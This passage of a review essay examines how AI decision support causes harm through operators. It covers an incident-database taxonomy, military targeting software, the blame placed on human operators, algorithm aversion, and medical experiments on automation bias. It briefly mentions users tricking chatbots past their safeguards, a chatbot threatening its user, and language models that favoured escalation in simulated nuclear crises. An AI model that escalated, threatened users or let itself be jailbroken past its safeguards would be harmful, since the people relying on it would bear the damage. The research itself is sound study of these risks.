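The study by Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most direct attempt to sort real incidents by how the harm occurred. Hoffmann closely read over 200 of the more than 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection, and identified six mechanisms of harm.

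| Mechanism | Intentional? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm by design | Yes | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | Yes | Hackers who write phishing messages with ChatGPT |
| Attacks on AI systems | Yes | Users who trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failures | No | An Arkansas algorithm that wrongly cut disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failures of human oversight | No | The ETS reviewers |
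| Integration harm | No | A Starbucks scheduling tool that gave staff erratic hours |

The first set of incidents was not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore checked the scheme on 200 incidents drawn at random. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, or about 45%, more than any other mechanism. Another 48 had too little information to tell harm by design from misuse. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Most of the incidents arose from unintentional mechanisms.

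That result supports the case for well-meaning operators less than it seems, because an AI failure is not the same as an operator's error. Some AI failures involve no operator, such as a chatbot that threatens the person using it. Others do involve one. Hoffmann counts wrongful arrests after faulty face-recognition matches as AI failures, although a police officer had to act on each match. In Arkansas, neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look. The 89 incidents probably include many in which a person could have stopped the harm, but the study does not count them separately. Hoffmann also assumed that harm was unintentional in borderline cases without evidence to the contrary, which raises the count of unintentional harms.

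The database relies on journalists, so it is a poor measure of how often incidents happen. Hoffmann warns that it contains too many attention-grabbing incidents and may underrepresent quieter harms compared with deliberate misuse. Unlike a celebrity deepfake, a missed tumour may never reach a journalist, because neither the patient nor the doctor knows that the software was involved. The ETS case appears as one example even though it affected thousands of people. Nobody knows how many times people used these systems without harm, so the database can't be used to calculate an error rate.

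The totals also depend on how the incidents are classified. The AI Incident Database publishes an automatic classification, based on a different scheme, that puts slightly more incidents under malicious actors and misuse (283) than under failures and limitations of AI systems (261).

There is stronger evidence that serious harm often involves simple, single-purpose software. Hoffmann concludes that harm so far has been only weakly related to a model's capability. A framework limited to the most capable models would never have covered the ETS voice software. But past harm is weak evidence about an attack that nobody has yet managed to carry out, so we can't use it to determine how the two threats compare.

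### Military decision support

Hoffmann classifies targeting software as harm by design because its purpose is to harm an enemy, but notes that such systems can also fail and cause unintended harm. If an officer approves a strike on a family home because the software wrongly listed it as a command post, the officer intended to harm someone, but not that family. Counting the whole incident as intentional would hide the operator's error.

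In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that governments have neglected this risk. The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame the neglect on an assumption that human judgement is safe as long as a person makes the final decision.

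They describe how software can shape that decision beforehand. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list, and new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only forces already in place. The software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of the harm to civilians. The officers weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. They make the choice themselves, but the ranking, the options and the estimate came from the software, and they have little time to verify them.

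The best answer to the objection about severity is that a commander already has many weapons and the legal authority to use them, while a terrorist has to obtain one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also point to simulated nuclear crises in which leading language models showed a marked bias towards escalation under time pressure. A commander who trusted such advice in a real crisis could unintentionally cause harm on the scale that AI developers associate with attackers. The memo does not show that this has happened. Its examples of technical failures come from experiments, and it gives no figures on how often officers accept bad advice.

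The memo lists enemy sabotage and automation bias as separate problems, but sabotage can exploit automation bias. An enemy who feeds false sensor data to targeting software usually needs an analyst to believe the result, so a threat model that leaves out the operator will underestimate what the enemy can do. Analysts who check recommendations against independent sources would catch some attacks as well as some honest errors, though a skilled enemy could try to corrupt those sources too.

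Rosen and Anderson-Samways make four recommendations to the Pentagon:

1. Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. One named person would be accountable for each engagement, operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the software would keep readable records of its reasoning. Lawyers would also review these systems as a means or method of warfare.
2. Pay for research and testing to make the systems more reliable, harder to tamper with and more faithful to their operators' intent.
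3. Set purchasing standards for reliability and for how easily people can monitor a system.
4. Train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise the ways these systems fail.

The demand for careful review is the least convincing part. The students in the prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues received the same kind of instruction and still missed most of the dangers when the software was wrong. Naming an accountable person should make it easier to investigate a bad strike afterwards, but the result of *Check the box!* gives little reason to expect more thorough checking beforehand. Careful review also takes time, and armies buy this software largely to make decisions faster. A minimum review time for each target would be easier to enforce than an instruction to be careful, though commanders would have to give up some of that speed.

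## The case against focusing on operators' overtrust

Some critics accept that operators approve bad recommendations but attribute this to the organisation that sets their quota. Suppose a commander wants 50 new targets a day and has two analysts, each on an eight-hour shift, check the software's recommendations. They have about 19 minutes per target. If a proper check takes two hours, they can do eight a day and will have to skimp on the rest, and training them to distrust the software would not give them more time.

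Other critics doubt that overtrust is the main problem. They argue that people reject so much good advice that teaching them to be warier could do more harm than good. These critics may want people to overrule the software less often, whereas those who blame the quota will want more analysts and a slower pace.

### Who sets the pace and who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, an operator who appears to be at fault protects the technology's reputation.

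One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

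The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, also received most of the blame in American news reports. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and a pilot had pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

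Elish's cases involve machines that largely control themselves, and they show how the press and officials assign blame, not how often operators make mistakes. Operators don't always get the blame, either. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the case and had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to become crumple zones just after a highly publicised accident. By that reasoning, an operator is more likely to be made a scapegoat for a strike on the wrong house than for a slow accumulation of missed tumours.

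Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a similar argument about decision support. Green examined 41 policy documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green argues that most research shows people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. In Green's view, the policies also make faulty algorithms look safe to adopt and shift the blame for their errors from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

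In Detroit, police arrested a man after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a crime. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, since they chose to put such a system into use.

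Green also finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis*. The court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in those cases the judge's discretion is not a good enough safeguard, because the score influences the judge.

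### The structural view

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to sorting every AI risk into misuse or accident. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to the person or machine that took it. They compare this to asking what set off an avalanche when it would be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914, where the trains worked as intended. Mobilisation timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions, which some historians think helped to start and widen the First World War.

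They propose asking whether the level of risk would have stayed much the same if one person had behaved differently. They apply this test to the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Elish notes that the safety driver, who was looking down just before the impact, faced possible criminal charges.

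The result of the test depends on whether it is applied to the crash or to Uber's whole fleet. An attentive driver might well have saved this pedestrian. But other drivers with the same dull job would also have looked away at times, so replacing one of them would have done little for overall safety. The fleet is the better comparison because a threat model is about how often harm occurs across many users.

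Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) applies similar reasoning to targeting. It argues that under international humanitarian law, a warring party that deliberately cuts the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions. By that reasoning, the commander in the opening example would be responsible for the quota, whatever the two analysts did with their 19 minutes.

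### Harm without any mistake

Faster targeting might also increase destruction even if the software and the analysts are always right. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises an argument developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. International humanitarian law does not oblige an army to strike every lawful target, and armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and attack them all. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

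An analyst who trusted the tool exactly as much as its accuracy warranted would still confirm all of those targets as lawful. Shereshevsky and Shany therefore look for legal remedies. One is to presume that a software-assisted strike is illegal if the expected harm to civilians exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that stricter rules could tempt the defending side to hide more of its forces among civilians.

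Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. Nobody has established whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software, or would use more people to find targets. Shereshevsky still considers the loss of restraint a more profound risk than deference to the software. Shereshevsky and two colleagues also tested deference in an experiment on approving strikes and found no evidence of automation bias.

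### Organisations act through operators

A quota causes harm only through the people who approve targets, so its effect depends on how they work. To decide whether 19 minutes is enough, the commander needs to know how many bad targets analysts catch in 19 minutes and how many they would catch in an hour. If they still defer to the software after an hour, a slower pace will save few lives. Good staffing decisions therefore require the research on operators that the organisational critics might seem to set aside.

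Green's own evidence that oversight policies fail comes largely from studies of individual judges, police officers and experimental participants. Green's proposed replacement, institutional oversight, needs such studies too, because an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the case before the agency could start. Green also expects that better design could improve oversight somewhat, but doubts that it could remove the problem.

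A threat model can include operator error without blaming operators. FDA's rules on medical devices start from the mistakes users make and require the maker to prevent them. The organisational critique is a stronger objection to threat models that list "human review" as a safeguard when nobody has checked whether the reviewers have the time, information and authority to disagree.

Quotas and understaffing can explain why an analyst approves targets in a hurry, but they don't explain curious use, such as a doctor running a child's X-ray through software designed for adults on a quiet afternoon.

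The argument about restraint is harder to answer this way because it does not depend on anyone making an error. It is a good reason to add harm from correct use to a military threat model, but it is not evidence that wrong targets are rare or that analysts will notice them.

### Why people reject good advice

The separate argument about rejected advice starts from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants had gone on to do. Before the main task, some participants saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned how each one turned out. Some made 15 forecasts of their own, some compared their own with the model's, and a control group did none of these. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine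 a bonus of up to $10.

In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was more accurate than the human forecasters. But people who had seen it work were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route thinks little of it, but may stop using a navigation app that does the same.

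This seems to contradict the research on automation bias, but the conditions were different. Participants learned the correct answer after every practice forecast, so they saw each of the model's errors. A radiologist may never find out that the software missed a tumour. Aversion is probably more common where errors show up quickly, and overtrust where they stay hidden. The participants also had to choose one forecaster for all ten paid rounds, which resembles a hospital's decision to buy software more than a doctor's decision about a single patient.

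### How a good tool and a good user can do worse together

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and its user, working alone, is right 80% of the time. Together, the user rejects 20% of the tool's right advice and catches half of its wrong advice. If there are only two possible answers, 100 cases turn out like this:

| Tool's advice | User accepts it | User rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right in 90 cases | 72 correct decisions | 18 errors |
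| Wrong in 10 cases | 5 errors | 5 correct decisions |

Their joint accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%, which is worse than either would achieve alone. Most of the errors come from rejecting good advice. Accuracy would rise to only 82% if the user caught all the tool's mistakes but still rejected a fifth of its right answers, whereas accepting every right answer would raise it to 95%, even if the user still caught only half of the mistakes.

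This tool gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so a person improves on its accuracy only by catching its errors at more than nine times the rate at which they reject its right answers. Someone who catches half of the errors would have to reject fewer than about one right answer in 18 to do so. A general warning to be careful could easily lower accuracy. If it led the user to catch 70% of the wrong advice but also to reject 30% of the right advice, accuracy would fall from 77% to 70%.

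The example also contains overtrust. A user who ignored the tool, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the tool's, would be right in 80% of the cases the tool gets wrong. This user is right in only half of them. The user has adopted some of the tool's errors without becoming any better at recognising its right answers.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

Results this bad are possible but not typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, enough to put the average assisted person ahead of roughly 74% of unassisted people if scores follow a bell curve. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23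 standard deviations, than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. When the people were more accurate, the combination outperformed them by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice. They illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which are shown in the table beside the invented example.

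| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 90% | 80% | 77% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the same gap among doctors. In the trial, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then a leading language model. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 percentage points above the physicians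 who used only conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30 points).

Some doctors in the trial may never have received the advice from GPT-4 that would have helped them, so the trial doesn't show that doctors rejected good advice. The researchers had refined the prompt they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot at most once. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in writing prompts, or ready-made prompts, might close part of the gap.

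The trial took place in late 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers in many fields. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the negligible benefit that Goh and colleagues found is not typical. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. More capable models have not closed this gap. The researchers' own checks on the AI agents were small, and the experiments varied widely.

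*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that AI only sometimes improved clinicians' decisions. Experienced clinicians may gain less than novices, though the findings were mixed. Explanations of the AI's advice could increase trust in it whether it was right or wrong.

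These averages may partly reflect how researchers run their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback, and those conditions tended to show better results from combining people and AI. This evidence is tentative because no study deliberately varied the feedback. Experiments without feedback may still be a fair model of screening, where the truth can take years to emerge.

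Some doctors and investors go further, arguing that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having a physician correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay that makes this argument in the journal JAMA, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They blame deskilling and algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts. They concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them have money at stake, since Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

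### Better breast screening with AI

The benefits extend beyond simulations. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of breast screening among 105,915 women in Sweden. The trial compared AI-supported screening with the standard practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. The software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and also supported detection, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

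Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, according to the medical reference service epocrates. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, and radiologists had less reading to do with AI. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it had interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. This met the trial's aim of showing that the AI group did no worse on this measure.

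This is much better evidence about ordinary screening than an experiment with planted errors. Romeo and Conti's review showed that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but a tool that is rarely wrong can still help patients overall. A hospital that rejected the Swedish system for fear of automation bias would probably miss more cancers. The trial tested the whole workflow, though, so some of the gain may come from sending difficult scans to two readers, and the overall figures don't show how radiologists behaved when the software was wrong.

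### Average gains can hide concentrated harm

A tool can help most patients and still harm a particular group. If 1,000 women with breast cancer were screened at the two sensitivities from the Swedish trial, screening would find 738 of the cancers without AI and 805 with it. If 50 of those women were scanned on a type of machine that the software reads badly, and detection among them fell from 74% to 40%, screening would miss 17 more cancers in that group, even though it still found 67 more in total. In the real trial, epocrates reports, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and breast densities, which is reassuring about those groups but not about every type of equipment or patient.

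An average also counts all errors equally. In the 77% example, the tool working alone makes 10 errors. The user corrects 5 of these but adds 18 by rejecting right advice. This makes the outcome worse if all errors are equally harmful, but better if following wrong advice is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. When software recommends a strike, wrongly approving it can kill civilians, whereas wrongly rejecting it may only delay an attack. In cancer screening, rejecting right advice can be the more harmful error, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning may leave a tumour untreated.

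The evidence on rejected advice supports using good tools, but overtrust can still cause harm. The evidence is therefore a reason to measure both kinds of error and the harm each causes. Taking doctors out of the decision, as the JAMA essay considers, would not remove the risk from naive operators. Somebody would still have to choose which patients the AI handles alone. If an administrator included children in a system tested only on adults, all of them would be exposed to the same error, and no doctor would be in a position to notice it.

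## How often clinicians follow wrong advice

The best experiments on operator error come from medicine, and they usually find that wrong advice makes doctors less accurate. The size of the effect is harder to say because some experiments compare doctors given wrong advice with doctors given correct advice, while others use doctors given no advice as the comparison.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

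Romeo and Conti's figure for very experienced radiologists who received wrong suggestions comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms on a screen that showed a suggested BI-RADS category for each. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

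Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right, but for only 19.8%, or two or three of the 12, when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, or five or six of the 12. The very experienced group consisted of five people with an average of more than 15 years' experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

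Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done alone. If the very experienced group would have categorised 65% of the mammograms correctly without help, then wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the remaining 17 points of the drop came from not having correct advice to help them.

Inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow AI suggestions that were too high, which can send healthy women for biopsies. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

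*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a smaller study that tested the same readers with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations both ways while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Of the cancers the software failed to flag, readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The comparison with unaided reading makes it much more likely that the software caused these omission errors. The readers also looked at the images differently, but only when the software's prompts were wrong.

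### Whether experience protects against wrong advice

Experience helped in the mammography experiment, but not enough. It helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. In some scans, the software flagged a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers in the mammography experiment chose the right category and how often readers in the aneurysm study rated these wrongly flagged scans as clear.

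| Readers | Mammograms: right suggestion | Mammograms: wrong suggestion | Brain scans: no AI | Brain scans: false alarm from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The very experienced readers of brain scans rated just as many scans clear with the false alarms as without them. Each percentage in the aneurysm study is based on only 30 readings, so the true effect on experts may not be zero. A plausible reason for the difference is that a false alarm about an aneurysm points to one spot, which an expert can inspect and dismiss, while checking a BI-RADS category means rereading the whole mammogram. Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI seems to help doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has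 tested it directly.

### Trained physicians and planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Advice from a language model is more like a BI-RADS category than a flagged spot. The model gives a diagnosis and reasons for it, which a doctor can't check at a glance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors who had studied language models would notice the models' mistakes.

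The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could use conventional reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered half of the physicians, chosen at random, the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

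Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice that included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

The average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on someone who reads it. Three of the six cases in the misled group came with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the misled group may never have seen an error.

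But the comparison group received good AI advice, so the gap doesn't show how physicians would have scored without AI. If they would have scored 80% alone, the planted errors lowered their scores by about 7 points, and good advice would have raised them by about 5. If they would have scored 73%, the errors did no net harm, and the whole gap came from good advice that the misled group didn't get. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 barely changed doctors' scores, which suggests that good advice may add little and that the errors may explain most of the gap. However, that trial used different cases, and its doctors didn't have this training. Stronger evidence of real harm comes from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI.

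The trial also cannot show what effect the training had, because every physician received it. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, in which case the training helped a great deal, or they might have lost the same 14. The group's follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), has the same problem. It tested a display of the advice's likely accuracy on 72 physicians, all of whom had AI training. The original trial does show that errors in the advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training.

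### Wrong advice from a person

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who reads a mistaken note from a respected colleague may also reach the wrong diagnosis, so the trial may have measured ordinary persuasion rather than a particular tendency to trust machines.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate whichever label it carried, and Sánchez reports that the loss of accuracy was similar for both labels. The label did matter in the trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, but the players were not diagnosing patients, so Gaube's experiment is the better guide to medicine.

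The objection gives good reason to doubt that doctors trust software more than they trust each other, but less reason to dismiss concerns about the software, because a faulty program can mislead far more doctors than one mistaken colleague can.

A fairer test of a new tool would compare it with the advice doctors relied on before, which most experiments on automation bias don't do. Suppose a doctor used to ask a colleague who was wrong 15% of the time and now asks software that is wrong 5% of the time. If the doctor follows both equally often, patients are better off, even though the doctor now sometimes follows wrong advice from an AI.

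### Pathologists correcting real software

Planted errors may be cruder or subtler than those real software makes. Three recent studies used advice from working systems. One is *Stuck on Suggestions*, by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), a study of 28 pathologists that Jovchevski and colleagues use as their example of strong automation bias.

The software estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast-cancer images and then used it on images from three collections. About half of its estimates were highly accurate, and the rest had substantial errors. The pathologists assessed all 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with the software's help. In each round, they assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25%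 as the true percentage, because one kind of DNA test requires that share of tumour cells.

Pathologists gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 38 of the 560 assisted readings (7%). That is lower than in the mammography results, but it understates how often they followed wrong advice, because the 560 readings include those in which the software was right. If the software was on the wrong side of the 25% cutoff in, say, 140 readings, the pathologists gave up a correct answer in 27% of those.

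The software may not have caused all 38 errors. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice. Nobody repeated the task unaided, so the study can't separate the software's influence from this ordinary variation. The same uncertainty applies to the 29 readings in which a pathologist switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

The finding that deadlines made these errors larger rests on only 19 wrongful switches with the countdown and 19 without. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Across all images, the software reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

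### An assistant that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure how often doctors and software independently make the same mistake. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations on deliberately difficult cases, with GPT-4o playing the patients. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses on the doctor's screen. In the other 120, it produced diagnoses that the doctor could not see.

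Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see the suggestion and 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not.

Doctors who saw wrong advice agreed with it 57% of the time, but most of that agreement probably had nothing to do with the advice, because a case that misleads software often misleads doctors too. A study without the hidden suggestions would have counted all of it as following the advice. The adjusted difference between the groups was 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 points in the assistant's favour to 37 points against it, so the result is compatible with anything from no overreliance to a great deal of it.

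The gain in accuracy also calls for some caution. The doctors could not look anything up in either condition, so working without the assistant was harder than it would be in a real clinic. The research team included the assistant's maker, Medsys AI.

### Rare blood diseases

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues gave 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five real cases each. The physicians diagnosed each case from the admission record, again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and a final time after reading the model's reasoning. In an earlier test on 158 records, the model's list included the right disease 70% of the time.

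The list significantly improved the answers of recently qualified physicians and of specialists in other fields, but not those of haematologists, who were already good at these cases. When the list left out the correct disease, which Yu and colleagues call a biased response, physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not help.

This is weaker evidence of harm than it first appears, because the main analysis combines unchanged answers with worse ones, and only the worse ones show that the model misled someone. A list that omits the right disease is unlikely to help anyone find it, so even a physician who ignored the list would probably leave their answer unchanged. The estimated effect is also very imprecise. The odds of failing to improve were 46 times higher with a biased list, but the confidence interval runs from 6 to almost 5,900.

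Physicians rated biased lists as less useful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so they may not have suspected anything while working on the case. The list format may not have helped either, since *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that physicians reading radiology cases followed wrong diagnoses more often when the model gave a list of possibilities.

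In the study, less experienced doctors gained the most from the model's advice. In the simulated consultations, the assistant also seemed to give the most help to doctors who were least accurate without it. But inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead in the mammography and aneurysm experiments. A hospital that gives a tool only to experts would therefore avoid some of the errors but lose much of the benefit.

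### Planted errors and real ones

The software in these experiments was wrong far more often than a good screening tool would be, but a deployed tool can also be very bad, as the last row of the table shows.

| Tool | How often it was wrong | Origin of the errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mammogram categories (Dratsch and colleagues) | 12 of 40 cases | Planted |
| ChatGPT's diagnoses (Qazi and colleagues) | At least 3 of 6 cases | Planted |
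| Visible consultation assistant (Cusacovich and colleagues) | 51 of 140 consultations | The software's own, on difficult cases |
| Epic Sepsis Model, in hospital use (Sánchez) | Missed 67% of sepsis cases | The software's own |

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before it had an independent evaluation. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians had little chance of discovering this, because they see alerts one patient at a time.

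As in the prescribing experiment, frequent errors may have made participants more suspicious than they would be at work. Frequent errors also cause far more bad decisions in total than a good tool would.

The balance of harm and benefit depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose that 10,000 patients see doctors who use an assistant that is wrong about 2% of them, and that the raw proportions from the Madrid consultations hold. Doctors give a matching wrong diagnosis to 114 of those 200 patients, but 80 would have received it without the advice, so the advice misleads doctors about 34. If good advice corrects one diagnosis in every hundred among the other 9,800 patients, 98 benefit. At the same rates, an assistant that is wrong about 20% of patients misleads doctors about 340 and helps 80.

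The doctors are equally credulous in both examples. Whether this does more harm than good depends on the tool's error rate with their own patients, which they rarely know.

### Loss of unaided skill

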